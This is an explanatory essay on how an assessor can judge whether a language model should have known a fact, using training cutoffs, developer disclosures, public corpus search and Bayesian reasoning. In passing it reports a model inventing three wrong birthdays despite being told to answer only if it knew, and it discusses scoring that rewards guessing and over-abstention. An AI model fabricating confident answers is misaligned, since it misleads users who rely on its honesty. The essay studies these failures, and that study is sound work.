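# Judging whether a language model should have known a fact when its training data is hidden

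## What it means to say a model should have known a fact

When a large language model answers a factual question with "I don't know", it may be right to abstain because it has no means of producing the answer, or it may be failing to give an answer it has. Reading the training corpus, the text the model learned from, would help an assessor tell which. The developers of the leading models keep that corpus hidden, so outsiders have to judge from other evidence.

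*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David et al., 2026) uses the question "Where did Oasis play their first show?" as an example of one that asks for a simple fact and takes no chain of reasoning to answer. The answer is the Boardwalk, a club in Manchester. Suppose a model replies "I don't know", and a fan objects that it should have known. The fan could mean that the fact was in the model's training data, that the model has stored the fact but failed to give it, or that any decent model knows such a thing. One of these complaints can be justified even if the others are not.

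### From the corpus to the reply

Developers build a model in two phases. In pretraining, they adjust the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to better predict each next token (a word or piece of a word) in the corpus. The model assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Given the words "Oasis played their first gig at the", a model that has learned the fact puts much of the probability on "Boardwalk", while one that hasn't spreads it over venues that fit the sentence. In post-training, developers turn this text predictor into an assistant by fine-tuning it on sample conversations and rewarding replies that people or automatic graders prefer. How readily a model outputs "I don't know" depends a good deal on this phase.

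A model could fail to give the fact about the Boardwalk for three reasons: the corpus never contained it, the corpus contained it but pretraining didn't store it in the weights, or the weights hold it but an ordinary question doesn't bring it out. The third is a recall failure. Calling something a stored fact, meaning one that the weights hold, requires a test. The usual test is behavioural and checks whether the model produces the fact under some favourable prompt, such as one that asks it to complete a sentence from an encyclopedia article about the band.

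Post-training can cause recall failures. In an experiment in *Knowing but Not Saying* (2026), fine-tuning a model on one specialist domain cut its score on TriviaQA, a set of open trivia questions, from 65.0% to 44.0%, while its scores on two multiple-choice benchmarks stayed level or rose slightly. Those benchmarks cover different facts from TriviaQA, so the comparison is only suggestive, but we would expect this pattern if the model could still recognise many answers that it no longer produced unaided.

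The line between a fact that a model failed to learn and one that it fails to recall is also less clear than the three places suggest. In *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on twenty invented facts one after another (one concerned a metal that melts when cooled), then asked about the earlier ones. Among the facts taught by plain repetition, they found 54 cases in which the model now failed every question. Yet in those cases the model still gave the sentence stating the fact a higher probability than before training, and the median case kept 69% of the original increase. The weights still held a trace of the fact, but not enough for the model to answer the questions. Under the behavioural test, such a trace counts as a stored fact only if some prompt gets the fact out, and an assessor who measures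 only probabilities could easily mistake a trace for a stored fact.

### Exposure, storage and expectation

"Should have known" can be held to three standards.

Under the *exposure* standard, a model should have known a fact if it had the opportunity to learn it, meaning that at least one document in its training corpus states the fact. *Parametric Knowledge is Not All You Need* (Kusuma, Qorib and Ng, 2026) adopts this standard outright to label questions for an honesty benchmark.

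Under the *storage* standard, a model should have known a fact if its weights hold it, however it got there. An abstention is a kind of claim that the model does not have the answer, and whether that claim is true depends on whether the weights hold the fact. This makes storage the most natural of the three standards for judging honesty.

Under the *expectation* standard, a model should have known a fact if models of similar size, age and purpose normally know facts that common. People judge taxi drivers in much the same way, without checking which maps they have read. The standard makes sense for language models because they tend to recall frequent facts better. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) reports a roughly linear relation between a fact's frequency and the likelihood that the model recalls it correctly. In the *LMEnt* (2025) experiments, models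 also recalled frequent facts better, but frequency alone did not determine which facts they learned and which they forgot. Learning and forgetting may also depend on when a fact appeared in training and whether the text named the people and places explicitly.

The table applies the standards to the Oasis abstention, on the assumption that most comparable models can name the Boardwalk.

| What happened to the fact | Exposure | Storage | Expectation |
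|---|---|---|---|
| The corpus never stated it, and the weights do not hold it | correct | correct | fault |
| The corpus stated it, but the model did not learn it | fault | correct | fault |
| The model learned it from the corpus but did not recall it | fault | fault | fault |

The expectation column never changes because the standard depends on other models and not on this one's history. For an obscure fact that few comparable models know, every entry in the column would be "correct", even in the bottom row, where the model has the answer and fails to give it. Expectation is therefore a poor standard for finding a particular model at fault, but it is still useful as a starting estimate when nothing else is available.

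### Why exposure does not settle the matter

A copy of the training data would not settle whether a model should have known a fact, because a model can fail to learn a fact that appears in the data and can also learn one that no document states.

A single mention may leave very little behind. Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, measured this effect in one small model, OLMo 2 1B, whose developer publishes both the training data and its order. They repeated the last stage of pretraining, substituting documents that the model had never seen. A coin flip decided which document from each matched pair to include. They compared the result with the original run, which was identical except at the substituted places. One exposure raised a document's average log-probability by 0.022 nats (natural-log units) per token more than its left-out partner's,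 making each token about 2% more probable. An increase of that size would raise a one-in-a-thousand chance of answering "Boardwalk" to only about 1.02 in a thousand.

The effect also faded, and documents inserted early in the stage kept at most 21% of their peak effect by its end. For papers that the researchers inserted up to 32 times, the effect grew almost in proportion to the number of copies. These figures average over whole documents, so the effect on the few tokens that carry a surprising name may well be larger than on the rest. A much larger model may also retain more from seeing a document once. Even so, a fact's presence in the training data doesn't show that the model had a fair chance to learn it.

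Documents can also contradict each other. For example, sources differ on when Oasis played their first show. Radio X's article *Liam Gallagher* (2020) puts the band's debut at the Boardwalk on 18 August 1991, while Far Out's *Where did Oasis play their first-ever gig?* describes a week of shows from 14 to 18 August. A corpus containing both pages gives the model two answers, at least one of them wrong, and it isn't obvious what it would mean to say that this corpus stated the fact. The survey *Conflicts in Texts* (2025) documents that such contradictions are common in web text. A model may still learn the right answer. *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026) starts from the observation that models tend to prefer the correct answer even when their training documents conflict. But general knowledge gives no reason to favour 14 August over 18 August, so a model trained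 on both dates might reasonably abstain.

Conversely, a model can infer facts that its corpus never states. In one experiment in *Connecting the Dots* (2024), Treutlein and colleagues fine-tuned a model only on distances between an unnamed city and known ones. The model could then identify the city as Paris without writing out any reasoning or having the distances in its prompt. The researchers also report that such inference is unreliable, particularly when smaller models have to learn complex structures.

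Models can also combine facts when they answer. In *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, Greenblatt (2026) asked models questions such as who won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in the year equal to 1900 plus the atomic number of technetium. Hardly any document will answer the question in that form. Gemini 3 Pro got 60% of these two-step questions right when it had to answer immediately, against 9.7% for the much older GPT-4. Greenblatt allows a small chance that Gemini did some hidden reasoning. That would not matter here, since the answer would still have come from other facts.

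A model doesn't necessarily know everything that follows from the facts it knows. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) and *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training* (2026) both discuss models that know two facts individually but fail to combine them, typically when the combination differs from the patterns seen in training.

The Oasis question allows a weaker kind of inference. According to Radio X, the band had been rehearsing in the basement of the Boardwalk before it got a slot upstairs. A model that had learned only about the rehearsals could reasonably guess the club. *From Data to Knowledge* (2025) notes that this makes it difficult to count how often a model has been exposed to a fact, because text that does not state the fact may still contain enough information to answer the question or guess well. If either kind of inference has left the fact in the weights, so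 that a favourable prompt draws it out, then abstaining is correct by exposure but a fault by storage, which is the reverse of the table's middle row.

### Why the cause matters

Each cause has its own remedy. If the corpus lacked the fact, the developer can add documents that contain it or give the model a search tool. If the corpus had the fact but the model did not learn it, a larger model may help, as may more or better mentions of the fact. O'Neill and colleagues found that varied mentions help a lot. When they trained a model on one statement repeatedly, it scored 26 to 28 percentage points lower on using the fact than on repeating it. Training on 24 varied examples of the same fact shrank the gap to 3 or 4 points. If the model learned the fact but fails to recall it, more data may not help, and Calderon and colleagues recommend work on post-training instead.

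The wrong diagnosis can do harm. Suppose a developer decides, on the exposure standard, that the model should have known about the Boardwalk, and penalises it for abstaining. If the weights hold the fact, the penalty pushes the model towards stating it. If they do not, the model is most likely to learn to answer later questions by naming some club instead of saying it doesn't know.

*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) compares the expected scores for guessing and abstaining. Suppose a test gives one point for a correct answer and nothing for anything else. If the model's best guess has probability *p* of being right, guessing scores *p* on average and abstaining scores zero, so guessing is better whenever *p* is above zero. Under this scoring, a model that knows only that Oasis came from Manchester, and has a one-in-ten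 chance of naming the right club, should always name one. If each wrong answer instead loses *L* points, guessing scores *p* − (1 − *p*)*L* on average, which is positive only when *p* is greater than *L*/(1 + *L*). With a penalty of 3, the model gains by answering only when it is more than 75% likely to be right.

Pretraining already encourages guessing, since it rewards plausible continuations and a made-up date is as plausible as a true one. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025, earlier version) reports asking DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday, with the instruction to respond only if it knew. On three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. Post-training can discourage guessing. In the experiments of *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026), a moderate reward for saying "I don't know" cut wrong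 answers without a severe loss of performance. Too large a reward, or one given for the wrong questions, should cause over-abstention, where the model declines questions it could have answered correctly. To avoid both wrong answers and over-abstention, a developer needs to know which abstentions were correct.

### What an outsider can observe

How much of this anyone can check depends on what the developer has released. With a closed model, such as GPT-5, both the weights and the training corpus are hidden. Outsiders can question the model and read whatever the developer discloses, and some services also return token probabilities. An open-weight model, such as Google's Gemma 3, has public weights but a hidden corpus. Anyone with enough hardware can compute the probability it gives to any text, inspect its internal workings or train it further. With fully open models, such as Pythia and OLMo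 2, both the weights and the corpus are public, so researchers can search the corpus for the fact.

Even then, absence is hard to prove. To check that their test documents were new to OLMo 2, Banaei and colleagues searched 8.3 tebibytes of its training data for matching runs of at least 40 words, and they warn that the search may have missed shorter or heavily paraphrased overlaps. A sentence placing Oasis at the Boardwalk needs only about ten words and can be written in many ways, so a search like this could miss it.

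An assessor can check exposure directly only for fully open models, which are seldom the ones people complain about. Storage is easier to check because an assessor can try favourable prompts on a closed model too, although failing to find one that elicits the fact is only weak evidence that the model hasn't stored it. To judge expectation, an assessor needs other models for comparison and some idea of how common the fact is.

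### Putting uncertain evidence together

Since no single observation decides the matter, an assessor needs a way to add up several weak ones. Bayes' rule provides it, and the rule is simplest in terms of odds. A probability of 80% is odds of 4 to 1, because the hypothesis is four times as likely to be true as false. For a hypothesis *H* and a piece of evidence *E*, the rule is:

$$\frac{P(H \mid E)}{P(\text{not } H \mid E)} = \frac{P(H)}{P(\text{not } H)} \times \frac{P(E \mid H)}{P(E \mid \text{not } H)}$$

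The left-hand side is the odds of the hypothesis after seeing the evidence. On the right, the first fraction is the odds beforehand, and the second is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. A ratio above 1 raises the odds, a ratio below 1 lowers them, and a ratio of exactly 1 leaves them unchanged, however striking the evidence looks.

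Suppose an assessor starts with an 80% probability, or odds of 4 to 1, that the model's weights store the Boardwalk fact, because comparable models usually store it. The model abstains when asked. Suppose also, with invented numbers, that models like this one abstain on 10% of the questions whose answers they store and on 50% of the rest. The likelihood ratio is 0.1 divided by 0.5, or 0.2, so the odds fall to 0.8 to 1, a probability of about 44%. The assessor then offers the model four clubs to choose from, and it picks the Boardwalk. If it would do so 90% of the time with the fact stored and 25% of the time by blind guessing, the likelihood ratio is 0.9 divided by 0.25, or 3.6, and the odds rise to 2.88 to 1, a probability of about 74%.

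Multiplying the ratios is safe only when each one accounts for the evidence already counted. An assessor who asked the same multiple-choice question five times and multiplied by 3.6 each time would end up close to certain that the model had stored the fact. But a model with a fixed bias towards the Boardwalk, perhaps because it is the only Manchester club on the list, would pick it all five times without having stored anything about the gig.

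## Checking dates and disclosed sources

Before considering how a model behaves, an assessor can check whether the fact could have been in its training data by comparing a date for the fact with a date for the model. Both dates take some care to get right, but the check itself takes only a few minutes. Sometimes it is enough to answer the question, since no model can have learned the result of an election held after its developer finished training it.

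The relevant date for a fact is when someone first published it. *LLMLagBench* (Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of the 1921 British census, which recorded Arthur Conan Doyle apparently holding a séance. That detail reached the news only in January 2022, so a model trained in 2021 could not have learned it. The dates of scheduled events, by contrast, are public long before the events happen. The Oasis question easily passes the date check because the gig took place in 1991 and Radio X's article about it dates from 2020, well before the cutoff of any current model.

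### Which date belongs to the model

A developer usually publishes a *stated cutoff*, the date at which the training data supposedly ends. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) points out that developers publish this date to warn users about outdated answers, not as a guarantee. The date may cover only pretraining, in which case newer facts can enter through conversations and ratings collected later for post-training. Some developers, including Mistral, publish no date.

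The *self-reported cutoff* is the date the model gives when asked. The *effective cutoff*, which outsiders have to measure, is the date after which the model shows little knowledge. The *release date* is the only firm upper bound, and it holds only while the weights stay unchanged. Anyone can confirm that for an open-weight model because they have the file. With a closed model, outsiders depend on the developer to keep each named version fixed. Paleka and colleagues think the vast majority of developers do, while Pęzik and colleagues call the release date less reliable for closed models. An assessor should at least record the exact version that abstained.

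A model can also state facts newer than its training data if a search tool or the system prompt (the instructions a developer places before the conversation) supplies them. According to Paleka and colleagues, the system prompt of Anthropic's Claude.ai reportedly mentioned Donald Trump's January 2025 inauguration, although the model's stated cutoff was November 2024.

A model's self-reported cutoff date can cause it to abstain. Paleka and colleagues asked the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, which has a stated cutoff of October 2023, when Joe Biden had met Xi Jinping in 2023. The model replied that there was no public record of a meeting. When they added a system prompt that put its cutoff in November 2023, it gave the correct date, 15 November. They caution that this may have been a guess, since the press was already discussing a November visit in October. If it wasn't a guess, the first reply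 was a recall failure that an assessor could have exposed by changing one line of the prompt.

### Measuring a cutoff with dated news

Pęzik and colleagues built LLMLagBench to find effective cutoffs from a model's answers alone. They sampled about 80,000 news items from 2021 to 2025 and had a language model draft about 8,400 questions from them. They then manually selected the 1,713 questions whose answers nobody could reliably have known before the news broke. A suitable question, for example, is who was fatally shot outside a New York hotel early on 4 December 2024. The tested model must answer briefly or write "I don't know". A second model grades each answer 0, 1 or 2 for how well it matches the reference answer, and its grades agreed well with those of two human annotators on a sample of 500.

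The researchers then put the scores in order of event date and look for sudden drops. They use PELT (Pruned Exact Linear Time), an algorithm that cuts a series into segments at changepoints. In its general form, it chooses the number of changepoints *m* and their positions to minimise

$$\sum_{i=0}^{m} C(\text{segment}_i) + \beta m$$

Here *C* measures how badly a single average describes the scores in a segment, and β is a penalty for each changepoint. Without the penalty, the algorithm would cut the series at every small fluctuation. Suppose six questions in a row score 2 and the next four score 0, and *C* is the total squared deviation from the average. Treated as one segment, the scores have an average of 1.2 and a *C* of 9.6. Cutting after the sixth question reduces the total to zero but adds β, so the algorithm makes the cut if β is below 9.6.

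The table gives the results for four models released in 2025. Where it lists two measured dates, PELT found two drops.

| Model | Stated by the developer | Reported by the model | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b (OpenAI) | July 2024 | September 2021 | September 2023 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 (Anthropic) | January 2025 | April 2024 | February 2023 and December 2024 |
| Grok-4 (xAI) | November 2024 | October or November 2023 | November 2024 and January 2025 |
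| Gemma 3 27B (Google) | August 2024 | November 2023 | February 2023 and May 2024 |

All four models dated their own cutoff between nine months and almost three years earlier than the developer did. The answer from gpt-oss-120b, September 2021, was the stated cutoff of the much older GPT-3.5. Many web pages repeat that date, and the model may have learned it from them. Whatever the reason, "my training data ends in 2021" is very weak support for an abstention.

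The measured dates need interpretation too. Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 1.25 out of 2 on events before February 2023, 0.93 from then until December 2024, and 0.05 afterwards. Pęzik and colleagues suggest that its main pretraining data may have ended in early 2023, with a more limited top-up later. But in their results, at least eleven models from nine developers show a first drop in the weeks of 19 or 26 February 2023. It seems unlikely that nine developers stopped collecting data in the same fortnight. A change in question difficulty, or in a source they all crawled, would explain the coincidence better. The last drop is therefore safer to read as a cutoff.

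Even the last drop in a model's scores reflects how it answers, not directly what it learned. A model scores zero if it never learned about an event, but also if post-training has taught it to decline questions about recent dates. Claude Sonnet 4 declined 95.1% of the questions after its last drop, and that figure doesn't distinguish between the two causes. For this reason, Pęzik and colleagues describe their result as the earliest *probable* cutoff. Lucky guesses or grading mistakes can also inflate scores, and they gave one model full marks on 7.9% of 252 questions about events after its cutoff.

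### Why the corpus is older than its date

The idea of an effective cutoff comes from Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024), in *Dated Data*, who defined it separately for each source. In their definition, a model's effective cutoff for Wikipedia is the date of the version of Wikipedia that fits the model best. To find it, they collected monthly versions of 5,000 heavily edited articles from April 2016 to April 2023 and computed each model's perplexity on them:

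$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})\right)$$

The formula averages the log-probability that the model gives to each of the *N* tokens, given the tokens before it. Perplexity is low when the model predicts the text well, so the month with the lowest perplexity marks the effective cutoff. The method requires the probabilities that the model assigns to a given text, which most closed models don't provide.

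For Pythia, the best match was March 2020, the date of the copy of Wikipedia in its training data. For RedPajama, the best match was mid-2019, although its developers had included a copy from March 2023. Because RedPajama is fully open, Cheng and colleagues could search its training data, and they found that more than 80% of the Wikipedia documents were versions from before 2023. Most had come from Common Crawl, a series of public snapshots of the web. A snapshot taken in 2023 contained article versions from as early as 2016.

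Developers try to remove duplicates, but their filters miss copies that differ only in spacing or citation numbering. Old versions of an article therefore accumulate, while the newest one typically appears once. A comparison between two versions of Pythia supports this account. The standard version, whose training corpus contains the March 2020 copy of Wikipedia three times, sharply matched that date. In the version trained on deduplicated data, the sharp match disappeared and the best match moved to an earlier date.

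This matters for old facts as well as new ones. Suppose a Wikipedia editor had added the Boardwalk to the article on Oasis only in 2021. A model like RedPajama, whose corpus includes a 2023 copy of Wikipedia, would still have been trained mostly on versions of the article that didn't mention the club.

### A fact from two months before the cutoff

A model also has fewer chances to learn facts about recent events, because fewer documents about them exist when data collection ends. The first news reports appear within hours, but biographies, encyclopedia entries, anniversary pieces and pages that copy from all of these follow over months and years. A crawler then has to visit the pages before the developer stops collecting. So a corpus that ends in August holds a large share of what people will ever write about an event from three years earlier, but only a small share of what they will write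 about one from two months earlier.

Gemma 3 27B might abstain when asked about a court verdict from mid-June 2024. Its LLMLagBench scores suggest that it had no chance to learn about the verdict, even though its stated cutoff is August 2024. The model averaged 0.88 out of 2 (44%) on events between February 2023 and May 2024, and 0.13 on events after 20 May 2024.

That second figure covers the summer of 2024 and more than a year of later events, but it still sets an upper limit on the model's average for that summer. If the questions are spread evenly over the whole period, about 21% of them fall between 20 May and the end of August 2024. If the model scored zero on all later events, its average for that summer would be about 0.13 ÷ 0.21, or 0.62, which is 31% of the marks. The true figure is probably lower, because the model probably got a few marks on later events by luck.

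An assessor who would give a 44% chance that the model had stored a similar verdict from 2023 should therefore give this one at most 31%, before counting the abstention as evidence. Marks are only a rough measure of storage, because they include half-right answers and count every abstention as zero. However, the benchmark's questions came from stories that ten outlets carried on average, and the model would do worse on a verdict that only a local paper reported. The abstention is probably correct by the storage standard, but it would be a fault by the exposure standard if the corpus contained even one early news report.

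### Facts the model cannot have learned

If the verdict had come after the release date, abstaining would be correct by all three standards, and no estimate would be needed. The corpus couldn't have contained the verdict, the weights could hold it only through a lucky inference, and comparable models of the same age would lack it too.

Such known absences also help in judging other abstentions. The Boardwalk example assumed that the model abstains on 50% of the questions whose answers it hasn't stored. An assessor can replace that invented number with a measured one by asking the model a few hundred questions about events after its release. The rate can vary widely between models. In the LLMLagBench results, Gemma 3 4B declined about 13% of questions after its last drop, and Gemini 2.5 Flash declined 99%. If the Boardwalk example used 99% instead of 50%, with everything else unchanged, the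 likelihood ratio would fall from 0.2 to about 0.1, and the model's "I don't know" would lower the probability that it has stored the fact from 80% to 29%, rather than to 44%.

A recent date in a question, however, is itself a cue to abstain. Questions about obscure older facts, such as who played at a gig in Manchester decades ago, lack this cue, so an abstention rate measured on recent events probably overstates how often the model abstains on older facts it never learned. Benchmarks of unanswerable questions, such as those about invented people, can avoid this particular cue.

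### What developers have to disclose

If a fact is old enough to pass the date check, the next easy step is to look up what the developer says about its training sources. Two laws now require some disclosure. One is the EU's AI Act, which requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of their training content, using a template from the European Commission (Article 53(1)(d)). According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, the template has providers list the websites that supplied the most data.

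The EU duty to publish a summary of training data has applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and models already on the market by then have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to WilmerHale's *European Commission Releases Mandatory Template for Public Disclosure of AI Training Data*. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission's AI Office has been able to check compliance and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of global revenue, whichever is greater. IP and Legal Filings' *The EU Digital Omnibus Agreement and AI Act Article 53* reports that lawmakers kept the August 2026 date when they amended the EU's digital rules that year. The Commission won't audit the content itself, so outsiders largely have to take the summaries on trust.

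OpenAI has published summaries under the rule. *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.5* (2026) is dated 29 July, four days before enforcement began, and *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) followed on 2 September. The second applies to GPT-6 Astra "and all subsequent releases in the model lifecycle", so someone assessing a later release may have no separate summary to consult.

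Since 1 January 2026, California's AB 2013 has required developers to post a high-level summary of their training data. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) lists the twelve topics the summary must cover. They include the sources or owners of the datasets and, useful for checking dates, when the developer collected the data and whether collection continues. xAI is challenging the law as a violation of free speech. A federal judge declined to block it in March 2026, and the Ninth Circuit heard xAI's appeal on 18 November. As of 28 November, the court had not ruled and the law remained in force.

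In practice, the Californian summaries have given little detail. Goodwin (2026), another law firm, found that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had named a specific dataset. OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* describes the sources for its systems collectively, as public data, data from partners, data from users and human trainers, and synthetic data. A reader can't tell from it whether the corpus contained anything about Oasis.

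Voluntary disclosure has been getting worse. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the third edition of a scorecard for AI developers, reports that the average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40, and that training data was among the subjects companies were least open about. Some of the fall may be due to changes to the index, since Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) explains that the team made several indicators stricter and scored some companies for the first time.

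A good summary can show that a developer used a source. If one listed Radio X's website among the largest sources of text, the assessor would know that the developer had crawled the site, but not whether the crawler had reached the 2020 article on Liam Gallagher or whether the developer's filters had kept it. Exposure becomes more likely, but how much more depends on how much of the site the developer took, which a list of websites doesn't show.

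If Radio X were missing from the list, the assessor would learn even less, because a list of the largest sources omits small ones by design and may also be incomplete. In a copyright case, Meta had identified only nine magazine issues over a 17-year period as training material, and the judge said the likelihood that it had used only nine seemed "rather fanciful", according to Law360's *Meta's 'Fanciful' AI Training Disclosures Leave Judge Doubtful*. Text from an unlisted site can also enter the training data through copies on other sites. RefinedWeb, the web corpus behind the Falcon models, excludes every page from wikipedia.org, but Cheng and colleagues still found Wikipedia articles in it that had been copied on other sites.

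## Searching public corpora in place of the hidden one

A developer's list of sources seldom shows whether a model was trained on a particular page, but an assessor can look for the page in text that the developer probably used. Much of that text comes from Common Crawl. Hugging Face hosts a copy of Common Crawl's monthly snapshots with an index that has one row for each crawled page, so a short database query will show whether a snapshot includes Radio X's 2020 article on Liam Gallagher.

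A developer who never collected that article may still have collected the fact from another page. To look for the fact itself, the assessor has to search the full text of a *stand-in corpus*, a public collection used in place of the hidden one. The assessor needs a tool that can search trillions of words, and must then judge how closely the public text resembles the hidden text.

### Searching for exact words

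Scanning a trillion tokens for every query would be too slow, so search tools sort the text in advance. *Infini-gram* (Liu, Min and colleagues, 2024) does this with a *suffix array*, a list of every position in the text, sorted by the words that follow it. The table shows how this works for the text "Oasis played the Boardwalk before Oasis played Wembley".

| Row | Text from this position on | Position | Word before |
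|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | before Oasis played Wembley | 5 | Boardwalk |
| 2 | Boardwalk before Oasis played Wembley | 4 | the |
| 3 | Oasis played the Boardwalk before… | 1 | (start) |
| 4 | Oasis played Wembley | 6 | before |
| 5 | played the Boardwalk before… | 2 | Oasis |
| 6 | played Wembley | 7 | Oasis |
| 7 | the Boardwalk before… | 3 | played |
| 8 | Wembley | 8 | played |

Sorting puts all occurrences of a phrase in neighbouring rows. "Oasis played" begins rows 3 and 4, so it occurs twice. The engine finds the first and last of these rows by repeatedly halving the list, which takes about 40 comparisons for each row in RedPajama, a corpus of 1.4 trillion tokens. Infini-gram counts a phrase in that corpus in under 20 milliseconds on average. The drawback is the size of the index, which needs seven bytes per token (two for the token and five for its entry in the sorted list), or about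 10 terabytes for RedPajama.

*Infini-gram mini* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) shrinks the index to 44% of the size of the text by using an *FM-index*, a structure common in bioinformatics that stores the last column of the table in place of the text. The column compresses well because equal words bunch together, as "Oasis" and "played" do here. To count "Oasis played", the engine starts from the end of the phrase. It finds the rows that begin with "played", rows 5 and 6, and counts how often "Oasis" appears in their last column. For a longer phrase, it continues backwards. It can do this because repeated words appear in the same order in the first and last columns, so the first "Oasis" in the last column is the one that begins row 3, and the second is the one that begins row 4.

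The real index works on bytes instead of words. It also stores only every 32nd entry of the list of positions and computes the others as needed, which makes searches slower but lets the index cover far more text. In the tests, counting a phrase of up to 10 characters took at most 0.4 seconds, and counting one of 1,000 characters took up to 25 seconds. The Allen School (2026) at the University of Washington, where Xu was an undergraduate, estimates that storing an index of the whole internet by earlier methods would cost about $500,000 a month.

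OLMoTrace uses infini-gram to match a model's output with the model's own training data (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025, *OLMoTrace*). It comes from Ai2, the institute that develops the fully open OLMo models. The system finds every stretch of a reply that appears word for word in the training data and can't be extended without losing the match. It keeps the long and unusual stretches (23 for a reply of 458 tokens), retrieves up to ten documents for each, and ranks the documents by relevance. Tracing a reply of that length takes about 4.5 seconds. Liu and colleagues warn that the matches are neither causes of the output nor evidence that it is true.

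OLMoTrace is of little use when a model abstains, because "I don't know" contains no fact to trace. The assessor has to write a sentence stating the answer and search for that instead.

### What is available to search

Public search services can disappear without notice. In June 2026, infini-gram's *API Endpoint* documented a free service covering several corpora, including the full training data of OLMo 2 32B. In July, infini-gram mini's *API Endpoint* documented one covering seven Common Crawl snapshots and two other corpora. The quickest way to check that infini-gram is working is to repeat its documentation's count of "University of Washington" in RedPajama, which is 2,349,754. In December 2025, Ai2 (2025) described OLMoTrace as a feature of the Ai2 Playground, a website for trying Ai2's models. Ai2's site still linked to the Playground on 30 November 2026.

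For recent events, the best stand-in for the hidden training data is probably the news archive described in *Infini-News* (Lazzaroni, Lasser and Solovev, 2026), because its articles are dated. The team built it from Common Crawl's news collection. The University of Graz's *A queryable corpus of (almost) all the news in the world* reported in mid-2026 that the archive's search service worked only from the campus network, but the team has published the articles and the index, so outsiders can run searches on their own machines.

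| Tool | Text covered | Size | Time per search |
|---|---|---|---|
| infini-gram | OLMo 2 training data, DCLM-baseline, Dolma, RedPajama, the Pile, C4 | up to 4.6 trillion tokens per corpus | tens of milliseconds |
| infini-gram mini | Common Crawl from January to July 2025, DCLM-baseline, the Pile | 83 terabytes | up to 25 seconds |
| OLMoTrace | training data of OLMo models | 4.6 trillion tokens | about 4.5 seconds per reply |
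| Infini-News | news from August 2016 to April 2026 | 1.36 billion articles | a few milliseconds |

### Searching for a fact

An exact search can miss a fact because the same fact can be worded in many ways. Gu, Jedidi and Lin (2026) therefore combined a looser search with a language model that reads the results in *NanoKnow*. They wanted to know which questions nanochat, a family of small fully open models, could have learned to answer from FineWeb-Edu, a corpus of 97 million educational web pages.

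Their search begins with BM25, a standard formula for ranking documents by keywords. For a document *D* and a question *Q*, one common version of the score is:

$$\text{score}(D,Q)=\sum_{t \in Q}\ln\left(1+\frac{N-n_t+0.5}{n_t+0.5}\right)\cdot\frac{f_t\,(k_1+1)}{f_t+k_1\left(1-b+b\,\frac{|D|}{\text{average length}}\right)}$$

The sum is over the words *t* in the question, *N* is the number of documents in the corpus, and *n<sub>t</sub>* is the number of documents that contain *t*. The logarithm gives more weight to rare words. If 20,000 of the 97 million pages contained "Oasis" and 40 million contained "first", "Oasis" would have a weight of 8.5 and "first" a weight of 0.9.

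The fraction grows each time the word is repeated in a document, but by less each time. *f<sub>t</sub>* is how often the word occurs in the document, while *k*₁ and *b* are settings, with *b* controlling how much the formula lowers the scores of long documents. With *k*₁ at a typical 1.2, one mention in a document of average length multiplies the weight by 1, ten mentions multiply it by 1.96, and no number of mentions can multiply it by more than 2.2. The formula ignores word order and meaning, so the word "gig" on a page adds nothing to its score when the question uses "show". Even so, Gu and colleagues cite earlier work in which BM25 was a strong baseline for tracing outputs back to training examples.

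For each question, Gu and colleagues retrieved the 100 highest-scoring documents and checked whether any contained the text of the answer, ignoring capitals and extra spaces. For the Oasis question, this check would accept a page about the Boardwalk gig, but also one that only mentions the band rehearsing in the club's basement. To remove such false matches, they gave a language model (Qwen3-8B) the question and the 256 words on either side of the match, and asked whether the passage answered the question. They labelled a question *supported* if at least one passage passed this second check, and *unsupported* otherwise.

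The search found the answer string for 73.9% of 3,610 items from Natural Questions, a set of questions that people typed into Google, and 66.2% also passed the judge. So the judge rejected every match as a coincidence for about one in ten of the questions with a string match. For example, "Rihanna" was the answer to a question about the subject of Justin Bieber's "Love Yourself", but the matching page mentioned her only as someone who had collaborated with Icelandic artists. On SQuAD, a reading test with answers from Wikipedia, 78.9% of questions had a string match and 70.9% passed the judge.

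To check the labels, the researchers asked a 1.9-billion-parameter nanochat model the unsupported questions, without giving it documents to consult. It gave the expected answer to 0.8% of the Natural Questions items and 1.5% of the SQuAD items. On the supported questions, it did so for 19.6% and 11.4%, respectively.

These scores give a rough estimate of how many supported questions the search missed. Suppose the model correctly answers mislabelled questions as often as supported ones, and never correctly answers a question whose answer the corpus lacks. Then about 4% of the Natural Questions items labelled unsupported (0.8 ÷ 19.6) and 13% of those in SQuAD (1.5 ÷ 11.4) are mislabelled. The true shares could be higher, because a search is most likely to miss facts that the corpus states only once or twice, and the model answers questions about rare facts correctly less often. They could also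 be lower if some of the right answers were guesses.

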